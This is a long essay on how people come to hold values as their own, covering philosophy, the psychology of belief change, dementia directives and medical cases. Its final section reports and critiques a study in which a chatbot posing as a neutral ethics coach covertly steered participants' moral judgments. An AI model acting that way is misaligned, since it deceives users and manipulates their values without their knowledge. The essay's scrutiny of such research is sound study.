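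Nadia's new value can be her own even though it came from her colleague. Values that people discover also tend to come from somebody else, often from parents who never explained them. And we don't say that a student who follows a proof in geometry is borrowing her teacher's belief, because she can see for herself why the theorem is true and could defend it if the teacher began to doubt it. Nadia could likewise argue with her colleague if he lost heart and went back to saying that people should look after their own.

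Following a proof doesn't make anyone care about its conclusion. But Nadia knew what she was doing when she sat in on the hearings, and she could have left.

### How discovery fails

Suppose a group invites Leo to spend a weekend with them and promises that he will meet his real self. He is lonely and bored with his job. The leaders ask him when he has felt most alive, and tell him that each of his answers shows a longing for a shared life. When he says he misses his sister, they say this is his false self clinging to the past. By Sunday evening thirty people have embraced him, and he is certain that he has always wanted to live with them.

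Leo's loneliness and memories were real. The group supplied the interpretation, along with a rule that any doubt comes from the false self, so nothing he notices can count against that interpretation. Omar, by contrast, was able to learn from his aunt that he had misread his regret. Leo's certainty may make him wholehearted, but he fails the third condition, and probably the second as well. The talk of discovery also protects the group, because Leo thinks he has only looked inside himself and doesn't realise that anyone has made a claim he could dispute.

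Milder versions of this occur in ordinary life. *Guilty lives*, an essay about authenticity at work, describes people who feel guilty for living falsely and try to relieve the guilt through small rituals of self-examination. They end up monitoring themselves compulsively, and the essay argues that the search for authenticity deepens the control it was supposed to free them from.

### How persuasion fails

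An argument can win because the listener is worn out. If Nadia's colleague had come back every night until she gave in, she might have accepted a conclusion that she would have rejected after a good night's sleep. But an honest person may also return to a subject several times. Gideon Yaffe's account of indoctrination helps to distinguish honest persistence from manipulation. De Marco and Cyr explain that, on his view, a manipulator keeps track of how the victim is coming to respond to reasons and steers her back if she strays. It therefore matters what Nadia's colleague would have done if she had raised a good objection. An honest colleague might have changed his mind, whereas a manipulator would have looked for another way to get the same result.

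That test doesn't identify every manipulator. As De Marco and Cyr point out, the psychologists could have died right after changing Sally's values, and her new values would be no more her own than if the psychologists had lived. Similarly, a leaflet can mislead people long after its author has lost interest in them.

Selective evidence is harder to detect, because every statement may be true and the listener may reason well. Suppose a campaigner shows a student footage of the three worst pig farms in the country and lets her assume that they are typical. If learning what he left out would change her mind, her new conviction fails the second condition. If an average farm would have appalled her just as much, he has misled her about farming, but her new value may still be her own.

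A value that began badly can also become a person's own later. Elsa might leave the cult, recover, and play a jazz record years later to find out whether she still likes jazz. If she does, and knows what the cult did to her, it would be strange to insist that her love of jazz still isn't her own.

### Who would still disagree

A strict believer in a pre-existing self will still deny that Nadia's value is authentic in the version where she is persuaded, unless the argument awakened something already in her. Such a believer could accept a weaker form of the conclusion by allowing that a self can grow by responding to reasons. A follower of Sartre will object instead to the version with the files, on the grounds that Nadia is disguising a choice as a discovery. They could also accept a weaker form of the conclusion, in which she found out something true about herself before deciding what to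 do about it.

Other philosophers object to the content of certain values. Reath's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998) contrasts accounts that let a person autonomously hold any value she accepts on her own with accounts that require her to be able to revise her values in the light of objectively reasonable ones. Some who favour objective standards would say that a woman who values her own servility isn't autonomous, even if she meets all three conditions. They accept that rediscovery and argument can both lead to authentic values, but deny that either could lead to that one. This view seems to confuse governing oneself with governing oneself well, though anyone who rejects it has to explain what is wrong with the Deferential Wife's position in some other way. Marina Oshana objects instead that a person needs practical control over her own life to be autonomous, so a serf lacks autonomy whatever he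 thinks. But he might still have values that are his own.

Incompatibilists, who think that nobody is free if earlier causes determine everything people do, resist the argument most completely. If causes outside Daniel's control fixed his curiosity about jazz and his decision to act on it, on their view he governed himself no more than Elsa did. They would need another explanation for why his way of coming to love jazz is better.

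## Can people tell how their own values changed?

Someone who says "I always believed this" or "the argument convinced me" can be honest and still be wrong about her past. Psychologists have tested such claims by recording what people think, getting them to change their minds, and then asking what they used to think.

### Remembering an earlier view

In 1973, the psychologists Goethals and Reckman asked high-school students for their opinions on several social issues, including whether to bus children to different schools to achieve racial integration. A couple of weeks later, they invited students back to discuss bussing in small groups. According to *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018), the students in each group agreed with one another, except for one who was secretly working for the experimenters and argued strongly for the other side. The rest tended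 to move towards that side. When they tried to recall their original opinions, they remembered them as closer to their new opinions than to the ones they had given.

PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes* adds that students who had favoured bussing, but were persuaded against it in a discussion, remembered having been against it all along. They said the discussion hadn't really changed their views and had, if anything, confirmed them. Students who hadn't taken part recalled their earlier answers correctly, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the mistake.

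The version of Nadia who lost an argument with her colleague remembers their conversation, but these students also knew they had been in a discussion and still did not notice its effect on them. Nadia has an advantage over them because she noticed that she had no reply and then took months to come to care about the tenants.

Wolfe and Williams ran two similar experiments, with 128 and 117 American students. At the start of term, students rated their belief that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Wolfe and Williams invited only those with strong opinions to take part. Six to eleven weeks later, these students read an article of about 1,900 words that presented the research from one side, chosen at random. They then rated their belief again and tried to recall their first rating. In the table, 1 means complete confidence in the side a student started on, 5 means unsure, and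 9 means complete confidence in the other side.

| What students read | First rating | Rating after reading | First rating as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, opposing article | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Experiment 1, agreeing article | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Experiment 2, opposing article | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Experiment 2, agreeing article | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

When students who had read the opposing article tried to recall their first rating, the rating they gave was about three-quarters of the way from their actual first rating to their new one. Some of this shift would probably have happened anyway, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. But that tendency would affect readers of both articles, and those who read the opposing one changed their ratings more and were less accurate about their first rating. Students who remembered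 the article better were no better at recalling what they used to think.

Michael Ross suggested in 1989 that people work out their old attitudes instead of looking them up in memory. They start from what they think now and adjust for how much they assume such attitudes change. The students in the bussing experiment assumed that theirs hadn't changed, so they recalled their new attitudes as old ones. If Ross is right, someone who expects a big change should overestimate how much they changed. Leo, who spent a weekend with a group that promised to show him his real self, might remember his old life as emptier than it was.

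The students were recalling their views on whether spanking works, which is a factual question, rather than a value that had guided their lives. Wolfe and Williams chose the topic partly because most of the students would have no children and no firm commitment on it. PsyBlog points out that people should find it easier to recall long-held attitudes that they feel strongly about. Nadia could easily forget how she felt about strangers during her fifteen years working on mergers, though she is unlikely to forget the work itself.

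### Defending an answer one never gave

People can also misreport an opinion they gave a few minutes ago. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to fill in a survey on a clipboard. Each person rated 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles, and the others rated issues then in the Swedish news. One statement was that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism.

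The survey used a magic trick to reverse some of each person's answers. The statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper, which stuck to the back of the clipboard when the person turned the page. Underneath were the same statements, but some had the opposite meaning, with "forbidden" changed to "permitted", for example. The person's ratings stayed the same. The experimenter then asked the person to read out and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed.

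Participants noticed slightly less than half of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one. Hardly anyone suspected a trick, and those who noticed something wrong usually thought they had misread the statement. Three judges who didn't know the original answers later read what the participants had said. They agreed that 53% of the participants had clearly argued for the opposite of at least one opinion they had marked.

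People missed reversals even on questions they seemed to care about. The reversals they missed had moved their answers by 4.4 points on average, and even people who had originally marked 1 or 9 missed the reversal 31% of the time. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing. Politeness seems an unlikely explanation, because the experimenters made it easy to correct an answer and afterwards gave people several chances to say that something had felt odd.

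Psychologists call this choice blindness. According to *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014), other researchers have replicated it in various domains, and people sometimes come to like the substituted option better straight afterwards. Hall and colleagues think some of their participants might have kept their reversed opinions if nobody had explained the trick, but they didn't test this.

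If people can give good reasons for an answer they never chose, the reasons someone gives for a value may not be what led her to it. Nadia may say she moved to legal aid because need matters wherever it occurs. She could believe this and explain it well even if she actually moved because she liked her colleague.

Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that the people in the park had no real opinions, because that would mean about half of all Swedes have no articulate views on the most prominent moral issues of the day. Another possible explanation is that people held values that conflicted. A man who marks that surveillance should be forbidden may be thinking of his privacy. When he reads "permitted" next to his own rating, he may think of people killed by terrorists and defend surveillance for that reason. He may sincerely value both privacy and safety, and have only an unsteady preference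 between permitting surveillance and forbidding it. The experiment can't confirm this, since it didn't measure what else people cared about, but many of the statements did set one value against another.

### Calling a change a discovery

Friends can judge a change without relying on the person's own memory, but their own values affect how they interpret it. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked people to imagine someone very different from themselves who used to behave in one way and now behaves in another. Participants said whether the change came from the person's true self (the deepest part of their being) or their surface self (what they had learned from society or other people), which is close to asking whether the person discovered something or was influenced. They chose the true self more often when the change was morally good.

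In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated the original studies with 803 Americans, up from 130 and 201 participants. They also found that people credit the true self with good changes more often than bad ones. On average, participants credited it with 2.72 of four good changes and 2.14 of four bad ones. For example, when a person gave up alcoholism, 65% of participants attributed the change to the true self, but only 35% did when a person became an alcoholic. The stories about a romantic partner showed no clear difference, and in those about a boss, participants credited the true self more often with the bad change.

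Participants' politics also affected their judgments. They read about people who changed in a liberal direction, such as from sexist to egalitarian, or in a conservative one, such as from atheist to religious, and rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that something deep within the person had always been calling them to the new way of life. Liberals' ratings averaged 6.11 for the liberal changes and 4.89 for the conservative ones, while conservatives' ratings averaged 5.57 and 6.63. Politics made much more difference than in the original study.

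A liberal and a conservative who read the same sentence about a stranger and disagree about what was always deep within her can't both be right. Neither knows anything about her past, so they have to guess. A friend of twenty years knows more and may guess less. But *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* reports that even misanthropes tend to think of the true self as morally good, as do people in three cultures that put more weight on relations with others. After Karl was argued out of his contempt for foreigners, his new friends would probably tell him that he had always been a decent man underneath.

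People may interpret their own changes in the same way. Lee and Feldman cite earlier research in which people saw their own true selves as morally good, and most people approve of a value they have just adopted. So they are probably too ready to call the new value a discovery. This is only an inference, because the participants in these experiments judged changes in strangers.

### How much values change in adulthood

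The believability of a claim like "I always believed this" also depends on how often adults change their values. Researchers can measure this without relying on memory by asking the same people about their values every few years. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, did this with 1,209 highly educated German peace activists and checked the results against a representative sample of Germans. They found that people's values kept developing in adulthood, though more slowly than when they were younger, contrary to what most researchers had thought.

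*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* covers 11 years of survey data. People who joined the survey before their fifties came to put more emphasis on values that concern other people. After that age, most values seemed to stabilise. So it wouldn't be unusual for a forty-year-old lawyer to start caring more about strangers, even if nobody had argued with her.

Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart, for *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*. They found that the values people considered more important tended to be more stable. Someone who says she has always believed in honesty is therefore more likely to be right if honesty is especially important to her. But the study covered only two years, and small changes can add up over twenty.

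People also seem to expect their values to change less in future than they have in the past. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The end of history illusion*, asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people reported a lot of past change but predicted relatively little future change.

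Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that Quoidbach and colleagues relied on people's memories of their past selves and had no data on how much those people had actually changed. This is a serious objection, given how badly students remembered their views on bussing. Those students underestimated how much they had changed, and if most people do the same, the gap between past change and predicted change is even larger than Quoidbach and colleagues found. But Ross's theory implies that people who expect to have changed over ten years may exaggerate how much they changed, which would make the gap smaller than it looks.

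Berreby reports a statistical objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Suppose, for illustration, that someone has an independent 30% chance of changing her mind about each of five things, such as her favourite food and her favourite music. Her best guess about each is that it will stay the same, yet the chance that at least one will change is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. She can be right to predict "no change" for each one and still expect to change in some way, so her answers don't show that she is under any illusion.

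*Personality traits are less stable than people think* avoids Jarrett's objection by comparing people's estimates with measured change. People consistently underestimated how much personality traits change. They did this much less for variables related to the self and identity, where the typical rate of underestimation was 14% to 36%. Values may be more like these variables than like traits such as extraversion, so although there is good evidence that people underestimate change in personality, it is less certain that they underestimate change in values.

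### Wrong about the past, sincere about the present

Someone can be wrong about how she came to hold a value and still hold it sincerely. In the bussing experiment, Goethals and Reckman compared students' current opinions with the opinions they remembered holding earlier. They could conclude that the students' memories had shifted to match their new opinions only because they trusted the students' reports of those new opinions.

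People can also remember accurately how they came to a value without sincerely holding it. A man may remember exactly which article persuaded him to give up meat and still eat bacon when he is alone. Eating the bacon counts against his sincerity whether or not he remembers the article. The best evidence that Nadia cares about tenants is that she keeps defending them when it costs her money and nobody is watching. She may be mistaken if she tells a new colleague that she has felt this way since childhood, but she isn't pretending to care.

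Nadia's mistake still matters for some purposes. On accounts such as Christman's and Mele's, whether a value is a person's own depends partly on how she acquired it, so an unreliable memory can leave her unsure whether it is hers. Her sincerity doesn't show that it is, since Sally was perfectly sincere when she woke up after a team of psychologists had replaced her values in her sleep. A false history can also make a person too confident in a value. If Nadia thinks she has always cared about strangers, she may take those years as evidence that her conviction has held up over time, and be less willing to listen to someone who disagrees. As Moran's account implies, though, even a correct history wouldn't settle whether strangers are worth caring about.

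When the history does matter, evidence from the time is usually better than memory. A diary or an old letter doesn't change to match what its author thinks now. Friends can help too, especially if a person asks them what she did and said ten years ago rather than what she was really like. The Nadia who went back to legal aid at forty has her old law school application, which is good evidence that she had the plan in her twenties. It is weaker evidence of how much she cared, since she wrote it to impress an admissions committee.

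## When old and new values conflict, which should others act on?

Nadia is well enough to decide for herself whether to act on her new values. When a patient is too ill to decide, a relative or a doctor may have to choose between the patient's old values and her current ones. Philosophers have discussed this choice mostly in cases of dementia. It also comes up when another illness or a treatment may have changed a patient's values, and when people leave instructions to ignore what they later want.

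### A patient with dementia

Suppose Edith, a retired historian, used to prize her intellect above everything else. While she was well, she wrote an advance directive, a set of instructions for her care in case she could no longer make decisions. She asked doctors not to prolong her life if she developed dementia. She now has dementia and no longer cares about her intellect. She enjoys gardening and music and is fond of her family. When she catches pneumonia, her son has to decide whether the doctors should give her antibiotics, which would probably cure her.

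Edith's case follows an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*. According to the entry, the orthodox legal view is that others should follow a patient's directive if she wrote one, and otherwise try to decide as she would have decided. They should consider her best interests only if they know too little about what she would have wanted. On this view, Edith should not receive antibiotics. But lawyers first developed this approach for patients who had lost consciousness and had no new wishes that could conflict with a directive.

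Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that earlier convictions should take priority. He distinguished experiential interests, such as having a pleasant afternoon, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good. Edith could be wrong about her critical interests, but they depend partly on her own convictions about how to live. She no longer has any convictions about her life as a whole, so Dworkin would go by the ones she had before. He also thought that respecting her autonomy meant respecting what she decided while she could still act on her convictions. He would withhold the antibiotics, even though she would enjoy the extra years.

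The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser thinks doctors should consider only the interests Edith can still have. Edith can't care about her intellect any more, so on Dresser's view letting her die would deprive her of several years of gardening without benefiting her. Dresser also points out that people who write directives may be wrong about what living with dementia will be like.

Her view is harder to accept in some everyday cases. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, the philosopher Franklin-Hall (2024) describes Mr Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease and walks around his care home half undressed. The staff leave him alone because he doesn't seem to mind, but he used to consider privacy essential to living with dignity, and his children are upset. If only present concerns matter, his children are wrong to think this is bad for him.

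Agnieszka Jaworska agrees with Dworkin that a patient's earlier values can at some point come to decide her care, but thinks he puts that point too early. *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (Jaworska 1999) argues that a person can value something without having any view of her life as a whole. She only has to be able to say something about why it is good and to recognise that she could be mistaken. If Edith thinks it is important to be kind to her grandchildren, and feels ashamed when she snaps at them, she still has values. She may be too confused to act on them alone, but her son can help her. In that case, he should ask for the antibiotics. If she valued nothing, and enjoyed the garden only as a warm place to sit, he should follow the directive. In later work, Jaworska lowered the threshold further, so that a patient's present outlook counts as long as she can care about something in a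 sustained way, even if she doesn't judge whether it is good.

### The Revision Model

Dworkin and Jaworska both let authority pass all at once from a patient's present outlook to her past one. Franklin-Hall thinks this leads to odd results. He describes Ms Bell, who always wanted certain heirlooms to stay in the family but now, with dementia, happily gives them to her neighbours. Suppose that at 85 she still cares about making people happy, but by 88 she no longer cares about anything. On Jaworska's later view, keeping the heirlooms in the family isn't good for Ms Bell at 85 but becomes good for her again at 88. If her daughter foresaw this, she might have to protect the heirlooms now for an interest her mother doesn't currently have.

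Franklin-Hall proposes considering each value separately, an approach he calls the Revision Model. A healthy person who gives up a value still understands what used to appeal to her about it, so others can ask her to answer for the change, and her new view replaces the old one. If dementia has left someone unable to understand or appreciate an old value, she has never really revised it. Franklin-Hall quotes Dennis McKerlie's remark that such a patient "did not change her mind, the disease changed her mind". Her old value therefore still helps to determine what is good for her.

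Edith's son should therefore find out whether she can still see why her intellect mattered to her. If he reminds her and she says she was a snob, she may well have changed her mind, and her directive loses its authority. If she can't follow what he is talking about, the old value still counts, but so do her garden and her grandchildren. He should also ask why she wrote the directive. If she wrote it because she expected to be miserable, and she isn't, it should count for less.

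If the old and new values still conflict, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining that the healthy Edith could watch her later self gardening, and asking what she would want. This Edith sympathises with what her later self cares about and knows that she is about to take her place. She might find the life as degrading as she had feared, or she might be surprised by how contented her later self looks and ask for the antibiotics. Her son may not know her well enough to say which. He would also be asking what an imagined version of the earlier Edith wants, which seems to favour her earlier values. Franklin-Hall replies that only a person without the impairment can consider both points of view.

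Others disagree about how much a patient's new wishes reveal. According to Walsh's *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, philosophers have mostly favoured the directive, whereas doctors tend to go by what patients want now. Walsh argues that living with dementia may change what people want, so one can't assume that brain damage caused the change. Franklin-Hall accepts this but thinks the cause is sometimes clear. If a devoted grandmother stops recognising her grandchildren, nobody would say that she has changed her mind about how important they are. *Dementia, Advance Directives, and Second-Order Volitions* (2026) goes further in favour of the earlier self. It draws on Frankfurt to argue that a patient's earlier preferences should usually win if she can no longer form desires about her own desires or meaningfully reject her old commitments. On this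 view, Edith would probably not get the antibiotics.

The Revision Model's answer depends on whether the person can reconsider the lost value now, regardless of how she lost it. Franklin-Hall imagines a woman who forgets her whole past in an accident but can think as well as before. She didn't reason her way out of her old values, but if someone tells her about them, she can consider taking them up again. Others should therefore go by what she values from then on. The same goes for the Nadia who drifted into new values after moving to a different part of town, and for the Nadias who changed by discovery or by argument.

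### Anorexia

People with anorexia nervosa restrict what they eat, sometimes until they die, and may refuse treatment while appearing to think clearly. Tan, Hope and colleagues (2006) interviewed ten patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents for *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa*. In *Appreciating anorexia*, a commentary on the study, Grisso and Appelbaum (2006) note that the patients generally understood the disorder and its possible consequences and could reason about treatment, so by the usual standards they were competent to refuse it.

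Tan and her co-authors thought these standards missed something, and introduced the term "pathological values" for values that come from the disorder rather than the patient. *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity* explains that a patient's extreme desire to be thin is likely to disappear when she recovers. On this view, a doctor who overrules her refusal of treatment may be acting on the patient's own values instead of values that come from her illness.

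But some patients have been ill for so long that the disorder has become part of who they are. Doctors may also call a value pathological because they disapprove of it. *The ability to value* argues that clinicians shouldn't decide which values are correct, and proposes that they assess a patient's ability to value instead. It points out that many patients badly want to be thin but also don't want to die.

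Patients often accept that doctors may have to overrule them. Tan, Stewart and colleagues interviewed 29 young women who had anorexia or had recently had it for *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (2010). Fifteen described losing some freedom to choose their treatment, for example through threats or pressure from their parents, although only two had been under a formal treatment order. All 29 thought compulsion was right if it was necessary to save a patient's life, and many were grateful for treatment they had resisted at the time.

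This gratitude is weaker evidence than it may seem. The researchers recruited through treatment centres, so they were less likely to hear from women who had left treatment and still resented it. A treatment that changes a person's values may also lead her to approve of it, just as Elsa might have thanked the cult for teaching her to love jazz.

Some of the women had a better argument, which doesn't depend on gratitude. They said saving a patient's life gives her the chance to think about treatment another day. Her doctors can accept this without knowing whether her desire to be thin is really hers, because she can't reconsider it if she dies. The argument wouldn't justify forcing treatment on someone whose life isn't in danger. Most of the women opposed that too, because they thought recovery required the patient's cooperation.

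The Revision Model does not settle these patients' cases simply. A nineteen-year-old with anorexia may remember why she used to enjoy dinner with her friends. But Franklin-Hall also requires emotional appreciation, and the memory may no longer mean anything to the patient. Whether she is answerable for the change would then depend on how much of her old feeling she could recover by thinking about it.

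### Deep brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes in a patient's brain, and a device sends current through them. Doctors use it to treat Parkinson's disease, and researchers have tried it for anorexia and depression. The treatment occasionally changes patients' personalities.

Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017) argue in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* that it matters a great deal whether the treatment has changed a patient's traits or his values. They discuss a 70-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who developed strong sexual urges under stimulation and was afterwards distressed that he couldn't control them. His values hadn't changed, so he could still judge whether relief from his other symptoms was worth it. Other patients become apathetic. If such a patient wants to continue the treatment because he no longer cares about its side effects,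 he is judging it by values it may have altered. His doctors should therefore give his preference less weight, especially if he wants something else when the stimulation is off.

Pugh and colleagues consider a change of values authentic if the person can make sense of it in light of values they already hold. Their example is Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. The ghosts show him that he will die alone and despised, which persuades him to become generous only because he already wanted to avoid such a death. When Nadia is persuaded, her change is also authentic by this standard, because her colleague appealed to her own reason for helping her friend's brother.

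A change can meet this standard even if electrodes cause it. Suppose a woman with anorexia wants to stop wanting to be thin, and agrees to stimulation for that reason. If it works, she can understand her new outlook as something she chose, even if she has no idea how the current produced it. The standard can also favour values that came from the illness. Pugh and colleagues reject Tan's claim that a pathological value can never be a patient's own, because someone who has had anorexia for many years may have built the rest of her values around it.

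Pugh and colleagues care about how a value changed, so they could disagree with Franklin-Hall about some patients. Suppose the man with the sexual urges had come to approve of them under stimulation. Pugh and colleagues would be suspicious of his approval, since nothing he valued before explains it. Franklin-Hall would ask whether he could still appreciate why he used to object. If he could, others should generally go by what he values now. But Franklin-Hall deliberately leaves manipulation aside, and a faulty electrode may be more like manipulation than like an ordinary change of mind.

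### Instructions to ignore one's later wishes

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them not to release him, however much he begs. Some people with bipolar disorder write similar instructions, known as Ulysses contracts. While they are well, they ask their doctors to treat them during a manic episode even if they refuse treatment at the time.

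In 2004, the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old Dutch man with severe Parkinson's disease. Deep brain stimulation relieved his symptoms but made him manic. Without it he was calm and able to decide, but confined to bed. His doctors switched the stimulator off and asked what he wanted. He chose to have it switched on again and to live in a psychiatric hospital, knowing that he might object to being there once he was manic. If mania kept him from appreciating why he had agreed, Franklin-Hall's account would support holding him to his decision.

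The case is different if the later self is healthy. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse consent if he ever loses his ideals and asks for it. In middle age, he does ask. Parfit thinks she might feel still bound by her promise to the young man she loved, as if her husband were now someone else.

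But her husband can explain why he changed his mind, and on the Revision Model his present values determine what is good for him. His wife may still have reasons to refuse, because she made a promise and because the peasants would benefit from the land. Neither reason shows that the young man knew better than his older self what was good for him.

Suppose that when Nadia planned to leave the firm after two years, she had told a friend, "Don't let me stay, whatever I say then." When she is forty and still there, the friend could remind her of this and demand an explanation. But if she had thought it over and now preferred mergers, he would have no right to send in her resignation. He would have a better case for holding her to an instruction about a passing temptation. Someone who asks a friend to keep her car keys at a party usually still believes, even while demanding them back, that people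 shouldn't drive drunk.

### Weighting past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a rule for people making decisions for themselves when their values change over time. Such a person scores each option by the values of each of her past, present and future selves, multiplies each score by the weight she gives that self, and chooses the option with the highest total.

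Suppose the persuaded Nadia scores her two jobs out of ten. Her past self didn't think strangers were her concern and preferred the firm. Her present self prefers legal aid, and she expects her future self to prefer it a little less strongly. If the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, legal aid scores 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 = 6.5. The table compares this with a second set of weights. (All the figures are invented.)

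| Option | Past self | Present self | Future self | Total with weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal aid | 2 | 8 | 7 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| The firm | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4.9 | 6.0 |

With the first set of weights she should leave the firm, and with the second she should stay. If her present and future selves shared the remaining weight equally, legal aid would score higher as long as her past self's weight was below 0.375. The rule also assumes that a score of 7 from one self means the same as a 7 from another, which is hard to check when one of those selves no longer exists.

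Pettigrew argues that people can owe their past selves something because they benefit from sacrifices those selves made. Nadia can afford a lower salary partly because her past self worked late for fifteen years, but it isn't obvious that she owes it to that self to stay at the firm. Franklin-Hall would give her past self no weight in judging what is good for her, because she is healthy and has changed her mind. Legal aid would then be better for her however she divided the weight between her present and future selves, since both prefer it.

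One could instead give more weight to values held for longer. Franklin-Hall objects that people would then have to keep track of how long they had wanted things. Parfit, who badly wanted to be a poet when he was young, didn't think this gave him any reason to write poems once he had lost the desire. Another possibility is to give more weight to the selves psychologically closest to the present one. That seems natural for Nadia, but if Edith's son did the same, her directive would lose force as her dementia got worse, which is when she most wanted him to follow it.

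There is a strong case for giving some weight to the scores Nadia's future self would give, because she will have to live with the decision. But Nadia can only guess at those scores, and they may depend on which job she takes. If she stays at the firm for another ten years, she may grow fond of it again and give it an 8.

The rule reflects how her values changed only if the weights do. Someone who agreed with Pugh and colleagues could give less weight to a self whose values came from a badly adjusted electrode. Edith's son could also use the rule, but he would have to settle the philosophers' disagreement before choosing the weights. If he gave all the weight to the healthy Edith, he would reach Dworkin's answer, and if he gave her none, he would reach Dresser's. To follow Franklin-Hall, he would need a separate weight for each of Edith's old values rather than one for each self, because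 she may no longer understand why she prized her intellect but remember exactly why she used to find gardening dull.

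## What do conversations with AI systems do to people's values?

People now talk to AI chatbots about their relationships, their work and what they ought to do. These conversations could change someone's values by argument, if the chatbot makes a case for a new view, or by rediscovery, if it helps her see what she already cares about. Researchers have shown that a chatbot can change how people judge particular cases, and that some people change how they see themselves after reading an AI system's account of their values. They haven't yet shown that chatbots change people's lasting concerns, partly because they have seldom measured those concerns before and after the conversations.

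### A chatbot with a hidden aim

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion by a chatbot on 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting his relative despite her poor performance, and rated each one from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to the chatbot for five minutes and rated the scenario again. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight again.

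In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change the person's rating. Teng and colleagues had instructed it to argue for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. If the rating was exactly 5, the direction was random. In the other four, a second chatbot discussed neutral topics, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

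| What the chatbot did | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness (first rating below 5) | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency (first rating above 5) | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Made small talk | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The first row covers fewer people because 21 of the 47 had rated every scenario they discussed at 5 or higher. Those who had been lenient moved by a point and a quarter, and those who had been strict moved by half a point. Teng and colleagues say the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings weren't statistically significant.

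The chatbot's instructions called it a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" and told it never to reveal which way it was steering the conversation. It was to bring up foreseeable harm and the duties of a person's role to make people stricter, or motives, pressure and whether the harm could be undone to make them more lenient. A participant could examine and reject these considerations, so this was partly rational persuasion. But the chatbot stressed one side while posing as neutral, much like the campaigner who shows a student only the worst pig farms. Unlike Nadia's colleague, who believed what he told her, the chatbot would have argued the opposite if the participant had started at the other end of the scale.

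Teng and colleagues conclude that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. Their evidence is that participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But a person can notice that someone is trying to change her mind and still like him. It would have been better to ask participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do.

### Would the ratings have changed anyway?

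Some of the change may be regression to the mean, the drift towards less extreme answers that probably also affected the students' ratings of spanking. The chatbot always argued for leniency when people gave high ratings and for strictness when they gave low ones, so it pushed them the way they were likely to drift anyway. The average for the small-talk scenarios can't reveal this drift, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ones cancel out.

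Teng and colleagues' overall measure of persuasion has the same problem. Suppose Mei rates two scenarios 3 and 8, and two weeks later rates them 4 and 7, though nobody has influenced her. The researchers divide each change by the first rating. If she had discussed these scenarios with the chatbot, both changes would count as positive, because both were in the direction the chatbot argued for, and her score would be the average of 1/3 and 1/8, or about 0.23. If she had made small talk instead, the rise would count as positive and the fall as negative, and her score would be about 0.10. The chatbot would seem to have persuaded her even though it had no effect.

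In their supplement, Teng and colleagues respond by splitting the small-talk scenarios into those people first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5, and comparing each group with the matching scenarios that people discussed. Only the ratings of the discussed scenarios changed over the five minutes of conversation. This is good evidence that regression to the mean doesn't explain the immediate effect.

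The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Between the second and third ratings, scores for the small-talk scenarios that had started above 5 fell significantly, as regression to the mean would predict, while scores for the matching discussed scenarios stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this to show that the persuasion lasted. But scores for the discussed scenarios had already fallen, so the later fall in the small-talk scores narrowed the difference between the two groups. Measuring how much of the effect remained would require comparing each group's change from the first rating to the third, which the supplement doesn't report.

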